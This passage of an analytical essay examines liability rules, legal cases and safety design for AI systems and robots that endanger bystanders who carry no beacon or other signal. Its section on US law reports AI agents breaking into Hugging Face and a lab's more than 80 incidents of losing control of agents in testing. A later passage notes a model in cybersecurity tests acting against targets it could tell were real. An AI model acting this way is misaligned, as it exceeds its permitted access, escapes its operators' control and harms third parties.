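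Coase's main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Two steers destroy $3 worth of crops a year and three destroy $6. If the rancher has to pay for the damage, a third steer costs him an extra $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to keep only two, and he gives up that money by keeping the third. Either way, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. Whether the rancher is liable therefore affects which of the two ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

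Economists call this result the Coase theorem. In the version given by Medema (2020), it requires rational people and no *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding the other side, negotiating, writing a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic". When bargaining would cost more than it would gain, the initial legal rule determines the outcome. A farmer and a neighboring rancher can negotiate, but a robotaxi company can't negotiate with every pedestrian in a city. Bargaining is therefore unlikely to change the outcome the law sets for people who send no signal.

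The example also shows that one party can pay for a precaution that another takes. Four steers would destroy $10 worth of crops, and fencing the farmer's land would cost $9. A liable rancher would pay for the fence, although it protects someone else's property. In the same way, a deployer could pay for bystanders' beacons.

### Sensors or beacons: a worked example

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi asked what the law should do when people can't bargain. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he set the goal of reducing the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as far as fairness allows. His best-known suggestion is to put the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

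Suppose 1,000 delivery robots work in a city of a million people. The company could fit better sensors for $5,000 a robot, or everyone could carry a $20 beacon. If both methods worked equally well, the choice would be between:

1,000 × $5,000 = $5 million for sensors

1,000,000 × $20 = $20 million for beacons

The company is the cheapest cost avoider here. Suppose that without sensors or beacons the robots would do $30 million of harm over the life of the equipment, or $30 per person, and that the law leaves this loss with the bystanders. Each bystander then has good reason to spend $20 on a beacon, so together they spend $20 million on a problem the company could fix for $5 million. They would do better to pay the company $5 each to fit the sensors. But somebody would have to organise a million people, and many would leave the paying to others, since they would benefit from the sensors either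 way.

Changing the numbers can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Cost of sensors | Cost of beacons | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $20 million | Sensors |
| Sensors cost $30,000 a robot | $30 million | $20 million | Beacons |
| The city has 10,000 robots | $50 million | $20 million | Beacons |
| A phone app replaces the beacon and costs each person $2 worth of trouble | $5 million | $2 million | Beacons |
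| Only 10,000 people are at risk, and a beacon costs $200 | $5 million | $2 million | Beacons |

If there are 1,000 people per robot and a beacon costs $20, equipping everyone with a beacon costs the same as fitting every robot with $20,000 of sensors. Beacons compare best on cost when there are many machines and few bystanders, so they make more sense for aircraft sharing the sky with a large drone fleet than for pedestrians in a city.

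The table assumes that everyone carries the beacon and that both methods work perfectly. Suppose instead that sensors prevent 90% of the harm, while the phone app prevents all of it but only for the 80% of people who use it. The total costs, including the harm that remains, are then:

Sensors: $5 million + $3 million = $8 million

App: $1.6 million + $6 million = $7.6 million

The app's large advantage has nearly gone. If uptake were 75%, the app's total would be $9 million and sensors would be cheaper again.

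Some people might still want a beacon after the company has fitted sensors. The average person's remaining risk would amount to an expected loss of $3, so a $20 beacon would cost her more than it could save. A road worker who meets ten times as many robots would face an expected loss of $30 and could sensibly buy one.

A court rarely has figures this clear, so Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed asking which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. A robot company can test what its sensors miss and change the sensors, while a pedestrian can do neither, which is a reason to hold the company responsible even when the costs look similar.

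### Unequal incomes and falling sensor prices

Adding up dollars treats $20 from a cleaner as equal to $20 from a surgeon. Suppose beacons cost only $4 each, or $4 million in total, which makes them narrowly better than the sensors. If half the bystanders are poor, and a dollar matters three times as much to them, the weighted cost of the beacons is $2 million + $6 million = $8 million. Sensors would then be the better choice, unless the people who ultimately pay for them are also poor, as they might be if the robots mostly deliver cheap groceries.

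Bargaining doesn't solve this problem. In Medema's version of the Coase theorem, the starting rule makes no difference to how people use resources only if, among other things, wealth doesn't limit how people express what they value. Someone with $5 to spare can't offer a company more than $5 to protect her, however much she values her safety. Damages for lost earnings create a similar bias, because injuring a low-paid person costs the company less.

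The answer can also change over time. In the second row of the table, sensors cost $30,000 and beacons are cheaper. If the price of sensors falls by 20% a year, it will be $19,200 after two years and sensors will be the cheaper option. Actual prices have fallen much faster. An early roof-mounted lidar for self-driving research cost about $75,000, and in 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced one for ordinary cars at under $200.

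Beacons can get cheaper too, but people still have to charge and carry them, and the number of bystanders doesn't fall. Robot fleets grow, however, and if the price of a sensor halves while the number of robots doubles, the total cost of sensors stays the same. A government that requires beacons because they are cheaper today should therefore give the requirement an expiry date, or people may go on carrying them long after they stop being the cheaper option.

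### Shavell on care and activity

So far the example has taken the number of robots and deliveries as given, but the law also affects how many deliveries the company makes. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates *care*, meaning how carefully someone does a thing, from the *activity level*, meaning how much of it they do. The paper compares two main rules:

- Under *negligence*, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires.
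- Under *strict liability*, an injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was.

A common test for how much care to require comes from the American judge Learned Hand. As Harris (1992) summarises it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. In the robot example, $5 million of sensors would prevent $27 million of expected harm, so a company that left them out would be negligent.

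Shavell's model starts with accidents that only the injurer can affect. Let *x* be the injurer's care, *y* its activity level and *l(x)* the expected harm from each unit of activity. If *a(x, y)* is what the injurer gains after paying for its precautions, society does best when this is as large as possible:

a(x, y) − y·l(x)

An injurer under strict liability pays for all the harm it causes, so maximising its own net benefit also maximises society's. Under negligence, an injurer that takes the required care pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it ignores that harm and does too much of the activity.

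For example, suppose a delivery by a careful robot still causes $1 of expected harm but is worth only 60 cents to the company and its customer after ordinary costs. Under negligence, the delivery goes ahead and society loses 40 cents. Under strict liability, the company would have to include the $1 in its price, and the customer would not place the order.

Liability rules are harder to design when victims can also reduce the risk, as pedestrians can by looking before they cross or by walking less. The company will choose the right number of deliveries only if it bears the whole loss from accidents, and pedestrians will choose the right amount of walking only if they bear the whole loss too. Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm gets everyone's behaviour right, because a liability rule can't put the full loss on both. Negligence leads to too many deliveries, while strict liability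 with a defence when the victim was careless leads to "too many" miles on foot.

Shavell describes choosing between strict liability and negligence as choosing the lesser of two evils, though combining negligence with a tax on the injurer's activity could avoid both. In most of the cases here, the bystander is doing something like walking to school or putting drawings online. Negligence encourages bystanders to do less of these things, as artists do when they post less work because of AI crawlers. This favours strict liability, since few people would want the law to discourage walking to make room for more robots. The argument is weaker where the bystander's activity is dangerous to others, as flying can be.

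Shavell's calculation leaves out the cost of running the courts and the fairness of who pays. *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) proposes comparing the risks that the two parties impose on each other, rather than total costs. Two drivers on the same road create similar risks for each other, but a robotaxi weighing around two tonnes endangers a pedestrian far more than the pedestrian endangers it. On this view, the pedestrian has a claim to compensation even if a beacon would have been the cheaper precaution.

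### When outsiders should take some care

People already buy equipment to help others avoid them. British law requires cyclists to use lights after dark, and hardly anyone considers this unjust. A light is cheap, it works for every road user who can see, and the cyclist can easily check that it is on. An aircraft's transponder, which also helps other pilots, has some of these advantages, but a beacon that only one company's robots can read has few of them.

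Full protection can also create *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences. Coase noticed that a farmer might plant crops in the cattle's path if the rancher had to compensate him for the damage. Similarly, a website that could bill AI companies for every download might stop offering them a cheaper bulk copy.

The danger is smaller for injuries, because money doesn't fully make up for a broken spine, so people have a strong reason to avoid one whatever the law says. Good detectors might still change how people behave. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball has argued that if driverless cars always stop, pedestrians will step out whenever they like. That could slow traffic badly, but the harm would mostly be delay for passengers rather than injury.

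### Could going without a beacon count as negligence?

The law deals with careless victims mainly through *contributory negligence*. Under the traditional American rule, as the Cato Institute describes it, people whose own conduct helped cause the harm usually received no compensation. A few states still follow that rule, but most, like Britain, now reduce compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the blame. A company whose robot hit someone could argue that the victim should have carried a beacon.

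Courts have faced similar arguments about seat belts and cycle helmets:

- In *Froom v Butcher* (1975), the English Court of Appeal reduced the damages of a driver who had not worn a seat belt, although the law did not yet require one. Lord Denning suggested a 25% reduction if a belt would have prevented the injuries entirely, 15% if it would have made them much less severe and nothing if it would have made no difference. He allowed exceptions, for example for pregnant women.
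- In *Smith v Finch* (2009), an English judge said that a cyclist without a helmet could be partly to blame even though helmets are optional. The cyclist still received full damages because the motorcyclist who hit him could not prove that a helmet would have helped.
- In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a cyclist who had hit a suddenly opened car door in 2011. A lower court had reduced her damages by 20% because she wore no helmet. The federal court restored them, partly because only 11% of cyclists in built-up areas wore helmets that year, so there was no general view that a sensible cyclist needed one.

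These cases suggest that a court could reduce someone's damages for not carrying a beacon, even if the law doesn't require one. The argument would probably fail today because almost nobody carries a beacon. The company would also have to prove that its robot would have received the signal and stopped in time. Lord Denning's exceptions might protect people who have a good reason not to signal.

The German reasoning becomes less reassuring if beacons catch on. As more people carry one, courts may come to see going without as careless, and people without beacons would get less compensation as well as less protection. A company could even reduce what it owes by handing out free beacons. This is somewhat fair if the device is free, private and easy to use, but not if it would expose the person to a stalker.

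A helmet protects a cyclist's head in many kinds of fall, whereas a beacon mainly makes up for a weakness in somebody else's machine. Legislatures could stop defendants from using the lack of a beacon to reduce damages, as many American states do for seat belts, instead of leaving the matter to judges.

### What current law says

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to setting a standard for how a machine must treat people who don't signal. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A careful human driver copes with pedestrians who carry no beacon, so a car that needed them to carry one would probably struggle to meet the standard. But the Act's standard is a level of safety, which might be only an average unless the detailed principles specify otherwise.

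Under a separate British law from 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The law also lets courts reduce the payment for contributory negligence, so an insurer could argue here too that a victim without a beacon was partly at fault.

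The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defects. Bystanders can claim as well as buyers. Claimants must show that the product was not as safe as people are entitled to expect, though a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove one. The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so it won't help an illustrator whose work an AI company has copied. Courts can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

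Much of US law on AI accidents is unsettled. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

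Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. The complaint says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalties would come to:

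80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count many more violations, such as one for each misleading statement, but the orders and the surrender of profits probably matter more. The case is also limited as a way of moving costs off outsiders, because although the state can sue without waiting for the victims, civil penalties don't compensate them.

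Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave states free to adopt stronger protections. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that in October Representative Lori Trahan proposed a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

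The scope of this liability will depend largely on how the final text of the SAFE AI Act defines "unintended". An agent that breaks into a stranger's server against its developer's wishes seems to qualify. A crawler that copies every page that lacks a refusal is doing what its developer designed it to do, so the liability might not cover it.

### Objections to strict liability

American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both very dangerous and uncommon, so a new kind of machine could fall outside the rule simply by becoming common. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that the uncommonness requirement is a mistake, because common activities can also cause a great deal of harm.

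Some economists doubt that liability adds much to safety. Hylton (2013) cites both a 2010 article in which Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky called the case for product liability weak for a wide range of products, and a reply by the legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky. One of the sceptics' arguments is that companies already have to make safe products to keep their customers. This argument is much less convincing for bystanders, because the customers of a delivery robot may never hear about the pedestrians it hits.

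Strict liability could hold back machines that save lives. Suppose a robotaxi causes $1 of harm every 100 miles and a human driver causes $5. Under strict liability, the robotaxi company pays the full $1. Human drivers pay only when a court finds them careless, so suppose they end up paying for a tenth of the harm they cause. The human then pays 50 cents, half what the company pays, although the robotaxi is five times safer. Applying strict liability to both would remove the distortion, but legislators may be reluctant to impose it on millions of motorists. Until they do, this is a good argument against applying it only to driverless cars.

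The policy writer Dean Ball fears that liability would harm innovation more generally. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he argues that software has driven American growth partly because its makers have faced little liability, and that lawsuits pay out as unpredictably as a casino. He would rather let AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and their business customers. The contracts could include money for injured third parties, and developers would be shielded from lawsuits in return.

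A reader replied below the article that contracts don't answer the main question, because a bystander has no contract with the developer. The terms a bystander would accept depend on what she could win in court without a contract. The reader added that the developer can improve its product far more easily than the bystander can protect herself, and that the expense of lawsuits is a reason to make them cheaper. The reader is persuasive on the main point, but defends liability for careless developers rather than strict liability. Ball's contracts could still work for bystanders if the law set a minimum payment that they could claim directly.

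Liability also fails when the company can't pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, points out that no AI company could cover a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A company that can lose only what it owns has too little reason to prevent losses larger than that, and the victims bear whatever it can't pay. Friedman would make the other leading AI companies pay the excess, each in proportion to how risky it is, which would give them a reason to watch one another. A company might take more risks if its rivals shared the bill, so he suggests that the rivals should normally pay only after the company has run out of money. Compulsory insurance would do more for someone injured by a small robot company with few assets, but both schemes work only if courts hold companies liable.

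## Whether an aligned system must be safe around people who do not cooperate

Liability settles who pays after an AI system has hurt somebody. A safety requirement limits how much harm the system may do in the first place, and it has to specify whose behaviour the system must cope with. It can take this form:

for every behaviour *h* in the set *H*, expected harm ≤ *L*

Here *h* is one way a third party might behave, such as waiting at the kerb with a beacon or running out from between parked cars. *L* is the highest average harm per encounter that the rule allows, where the average is taken over chance events such as a wet road. The limit applies to each behaviour separately, so a deployer can't offset a high risk to one group with a low risk to another. Robustness to non-cooperation means that *H* includes the behaviour of people who send no signal.

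Most of the disagreement is about how large *H* should be. For a delivery robot, it could contain:

- only people who signal, such as a pedestrian with a working beacon
- everyone whose behaviour is reasonably foreseeable, including a child without a beacon who runs after a ball
- everyone, including a teenager who shines a laser into the robot's cameras to make it crash

The child is non-cooperative, while the teenager is hostile. Engineers can estimate how often children run out by watching streets, and the children won't change their behaviour to defeat a better robot. An attacker, however, looks for whatever the engineers missed and tries something else once they fix it. The largest *H* therefore requires protection against the worst behaviour anyone can devise. A deployer may owe an attacker less than it owes a child, but software that treats every silent person as a possible attacker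 would endanger the child.

### Assistance games and the helpful human

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and much of their theory concerns a person who wants to help. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot, now often called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot has to learn this from what the human does, so the human benefits from teaching it.

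In one example, a woman makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 52 cents and a staple at 48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth $1.04. A robot that started with no idea of her tastes would infer that she probably likes paperclips much more than staples, and would make 90 of them, worth $46.80. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 4 cents, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth $50.

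Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as if the robot weren't there is generally not the best way to teach it. They also acknowledged that a real system would face coordination problems, because their best solution assumes the person and the robot can agree on a plan beforehand.

It is reasonable to expect this help from an owner who wants the robot to work. But the only players in the game are the robot and its user, so a passer-by is part of the surroundings, and the robot protects her only to the extent that its user cares about her. The paper suggests extending the game to groups of people with competing objectives. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational, but the human still teaches the robot in their solutions.

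### When the robot expects a lesson and nobody is teaching

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what a robot should assume if it doesn't know whether a person is teaching. In their example, the robot tries to learn whether people may walk on the grass by watching someone walk. If they may, a *literal* human, who is just going somewhere, takes the grass or the pavement equally often, while a *pedagogic* human always takes the grass to show the robot that it is allowed.

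Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees a woman on the pavement. If it assumes that she is literal, it lowers that chance to one in three. If it assumes that she is teaching, it takes her staying off the grass as a message that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on it if it were allowed.

Milli and Dragan proved that the shared payoff always follows this order, though neighbouring rows can tie:

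| Rank | What the human does | What the robot assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaches | The human is teaching |
| 2 | Teaches | The human is literal |
| 3 | Acts literally | The human is literal |
| 4 | Acts literally | The human is teaching |

Rank 1 beats rank 2, and rank 3 beats rank 4, because each kind of human gets the best result from the robot designed for that kind. Rank 2 beats rank 3 under the model's assumption that teaching never makes a literal robot do worse. A robot that relies on help therefore gives the best result when the human helps and the worst when the human doesn't.

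The paper also reports a test of the idea on recordings of 60 people moving through a grid of coloured tiles, where some colours cost points. One group played only for themselves, while the other knew that a learner would study their route. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the robot that expected teaching. Only 70% of those people fitted the model of a teacher better than the model of a literal human.

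These robots were inferring goals, not avoiding injuries, and the theorem covers only people who share the robot's payoff. The results don't prove that a car relying on beacons is dangerous, but when designers don't know who will cooperate, they support choosing the assumption that fails less badly.

### Cooking with a partner who does not play as expected

AI agents often learn a game by playing against copies of themselves, which works well in competitive games because an opponent's mistake helps the agent. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows why this can fail in cooperative games. In a small competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 points because it assumes the human will make the best move, but it gets 1 when the human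 doesn't.

The test used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks fill pots with onions and serve the soup. Sixty people each played with one of three kinds of agent. One kind had trained with a model of human play built from recordings, and the other two had trained only with other agents. In three of the five kitchen layouts, the agent trained with the human model did better than both of the others. In the remaining two, it roughly matched the better of them.

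In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents trained without human data would usually go round in only one direction. When they met a person coming the other way, they would "keep colliding until the human gives way". Carroll and colleagues suspect that these agents scored better with people than in simulation because people adapted to them. A test that measures only the team's score can therefore credit the machine with work that people did.

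Later researchers gave their agents more varied partners, in effect enlarging *H* during training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained only with partners who played efficiently. When a person preferred to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled the plan by adding onions, so the paper recommends training with partners whose preferences lower the score. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with several agents in the ring-shaped kitchen. The agent trained on a wide range of playing styles scored higher with them than people had scored with an expert human partner.

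The people in these experiments were still partners. In *CooT* (2025), a more recent Overcooked study, participants read a page of instructions and played a warm-up round before their 21 games. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has had no instructions or practice, and only wants to get past it.

### What developers ask of their models

Language models now act on websites and in other people's computer systems, and their developers have written down what the models owe to people who don't use them. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *principals*, on whose behalf Anthropic's Claude models act, from third parties, whose interests the models should still consider. Third parties don't have to send a signal to receive this consideration. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing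 it. If a user's wishes conflict with other people's wellbeing, Claude should behave like a contractor who "won’t violate safety codes that protect others". It should weigh factors including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is, whether anyone consented to it, and how vulnerable the people involved are.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models to prefer actions that are "minimally disruptive" to non-users as well as users. It also tells them to act as if side effects are real, even in what is probably a test, unless their instructions explicitly state otherwise. This default would protect outsiders who have no way to show an agent that they are real. But the exception could remove that protection when the instructions are wrong, as they were in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

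Both documents prohibit some things absolutely, but otherwise the model mostly has to weigh harms against benefits, and neither document sets a figure for *L*. The model can therefore deal sensibly with requests that nobody foresaw, but outsiders have no limit to check its behaviour against. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### The freezing robot problem

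Trying to be safe around everyone can leave a machine unable to do anything. In 2010 Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the *freezing robot problem*. A robot crossing a crowd predicts where each person might be over the next few seconds and rules out any path on which it could touch someone. In a dense crowd these predictions cover all the available space, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

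Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side down a corridor three metres wide. They take up 1.5 metres, which leaves plenty of room for a small robot. If the robot allows for each of them moving 30 centimetres to either side, it has to treat each person as 1.1 metres wide, and together they block 3.3 metres, which is more than the corridor's width.

Better prediction reduces the uncertainty but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can get stuck even if it knows the path each person intends to take, because it doesn't expect anyone to make room for it. Expecting no cooperation doesn't necessarily make a robot safer, either. In a study of 488 runs through real crowds, published in 2015, Trautman, Krause and two colleagues found that a planner that expected none behaved unsafely more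 than three times as often as their best cooperative planner.

This objection is strong against the largest *H*, since a robot that must allow for people who never step aside may be unable to cross a busy station, but it is much weaker against protecting people without beacons. Trautman and Krause had in mind the cooperation that people already offer one another when walking in a crowd, which requires no equipment. A robot can also plan its route assuming that people will make room, while moving slowly enough to stop if they don't. At walking pace, it needs only about a metre to stop.

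Engineers have also found ways to reduce freezing. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that predicts where pedestrians are going and steers around areas where it would get stuck or be in their way. The paper reports that the robot froze over 80% less often in difficult situations than robots using earlier methods.

### What a car may assume about other people

A car can't rely on stopping within a metre, so its designers have to decide which behaviour to allow for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules that make these assumptions explicit. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. For one car following another, RSS requires a gap of at least:

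v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b₁ − v₂² / 2b₂

The rear car travels at speed v₁, takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at b₁ or harder. The front car travels at v₂ and brakes no harder than b₂. Suppose both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, the response time is half a second, *a* is 2 m/s², b₁ is 4 m/s² and b₂ is 8 m/s². The gap must then be about 40 metres. If the front car could stop instantly, the last term would disappear and the gap would have to be about 65 metres. Assuming that the front car has ordinary brakes therefore shortens the required gap by 25 metres.

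RSS covers pedestrians too. A car passing parked vehicles must allow for someone stepping out at a reasonable speed, and it is not allowed to hit a person merely because she should have given way.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gave a computer-checked proof that RSS prevents collisions between cars travelling one behind another. The proof holds only under its assumptions, and because it is about how the cars move, it doesn't cover a pedestrian whose reflective strips confuse the sensors. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS would lead to zero accidents if every car followed it. Otherwise, a car that follows it can still be in a crash that somebody else causes. A company could therefore truthfully report that its cars had never broken the rules, even if they had injured people who behaved in ways the rules didn't cover.

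IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, turns this approach into a shared list of the kinds of assumption a safety model has to make about other road users, such as how fast they might travel or how hard they might brake. It leaves others to set the values. It defines *H* by what is reasonably foreseeable, which includes much unlawful behaviour. People cross outside crosswalks every day, so the software in Uber's fatal 2018 crash, which made no allowance for jaywalkers, fell short even of this middle position.

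Any such list leaves out some people, such as a woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards. If the assumptions cover 99.9% of encounters and a fleet has a million encounters a day, 1,000 a day fall outside them. A fallback rule to brake for anything solid in the car's path, whether or not the software can classify it, would protect many of these people. Publishing the list also lets outsiders point out who is missing.

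### The cost in speed

A car that must be able to stop within *d* metres, whoever steps out, has to keep its speed *v* low enough that:

vt + v² / 2b ≤ d

The first term is the distance it covers before it starts to brake, and the second is the braking distance. The table assumes that an automated car reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², and that a human driver takes 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s²:

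| Distance available | Top speed for the automated car | Top speed for the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 27 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 10 metres | 40 km/h | 19 km/h |
| 20 metres | 59 km/h | 33 km/h |

Suppose parked vans line a street, and a person could step out five metres ahead of a car. To allow for this, the car must drive at 27 km/h instead of 50, which adds about 12 seconds over 200 metres. Five kilometres of such streets would take 11 minutes instead of six. If the car relied on pedestrians carrying beacons and drove at 50 km/h, it would have almost no time to brake for someone without one, and would hit that person at about 45 km/h.

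Hardly any human driver slows to 11 km/h beside parked vans, so society does not ask people to guarantee that they can stop. But the automated car can guarantee a stop at more than twice that speed. These figures are for a dry road and a sensor that detects the person at once. If a wet road halved the braking, the automated car's limit at five metres would fall to 20 km/h.

### Consent, capability and fairness

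One argument for a larger *H* is that bystanders never agreed to the risk. A passenger accepts a robotaxi's terms, but a person crossing in front of it has not, and not carrying a beacon doesn't count as agreeing. Requiring everyone's consent would forbid all driving, because every motorist imposes some risk on strangers without asking. A more plausible version of the argument is that a public body should set the limit on risk when nobody can ask each person individually, and that the deployer may not raise that limit for people who stay silent.

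A second argument is that growing capability makes robustness easier to achieve. The quick reactions in the table are an example, and a list of assumptions that was reasonable in 2022 may now excuse failures that a company could easily prevent. However, a system that can recognise people won't necessarily avoid harming them. In Anthropic's tests, clearer evidence that the targets were real hardly changed what Claude Mythos 5 did. More capable systems can also affect more people, including distant people who have never heard of them, which makes it less realistic to expect everyone affected to signal.

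It seems fair to favour silent people because so many of them are children, poor or disabled. But slower cars also burden others, such as a blind passenger who relies on a robotaxi. It isn't obvious that she should wait longer to protect an adult who could easily carry a free beacon but refuses. However, a car can't tell why someone is silent. A man who refuses and a man with dementia who forgot his beacon look the same to its sensors, so a rule that protects the first man less will also protect the second less.

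### When a strict rule would prevent a safer system

A requirement that covers everyone could also keep a useful system off the road. Askell and colleagues make a similar point about Claude when they write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'". Imagine a city where nine people in ten carry beacons and human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year. Automated cars that rely on beacons could replace those drivers:

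| | Injured by human drivers | Injured by automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| People with beacons | 90 | 10 |
| People without beacons | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 |

The new cars would spare 60 people a year from injury, which is a strong reason not to ban them. But they would also triple injuries among people without beacons, who would face more risk so that everyone else could be safer. One answer is to set *L* for each group at the risk human drivers already pose to it. The cars in the table would fail, but they could pass if they slowed down enough beside parked vans to cut the 30 injuries to 10. Waymo's low injury rates among people who carry no beacon suggest that this is achievable, at least on average and in the cities where it operates.

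This baseline is harder to apply to activities with no precedent. Nobody copied billions of pictures to train image generators in 2010, so a limit based on the past would forbid nearly all such copying, whatever the benefits.

### Adding protection for people who signal without removing it from others

One possible compromise is to let the system give extra protection to people who signal, as long as it keeps harm to silent people below *L* and no higher than it would be if the signal didn't exist. The laws of war treat civilians and hospitals this way, while the proposed US drone rule takes priority away from silent aircraft in much of the sky.

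On the street with the parked vans, the compromise would require the car to pass at 27 km/h even when it detects no beacon, since a pedestrian may still be there. A beacon would help the car stop earlier for the person carrying it, but wouldn't let it drive faster past everyone else. The main drawback is that deployers would gain little speed from beacons, so they would have less reason to pay for them. Their cars could still go faster when they had evidence that doesn't depend on the pedestrian, such as footage from a roadside camera with a clear view behind the vans.

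The compromise is also hard to keep once nearly everyone signals, because the lack of a signal then becomes evidence. As more photographers adopt credentials, a photograph without one looks more suspicious, and no rule for software can stop viewers from suspecting it. Designers can make their own systems ignore such evidence, though this sometimes makes them less accurate.

For AI training, the rule would require companies to get permission before using any work, since even plain-language refusals protect only the authors who write them. Developers who think training harms nobody would not see this as a compromise. The rule works best where both sides agree on what counts as harm, as they do when a car hits a pedestrian.

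Hostile people can exploit the protection too. A robber can stand in front of a robotaxi, knowing that it will stop. The car can lock its doors, call for help or back away without treating everyone in the road as a robber. Similarly, a cap on messages from new accounts restricts people without a credential, but at worst it slows them down.
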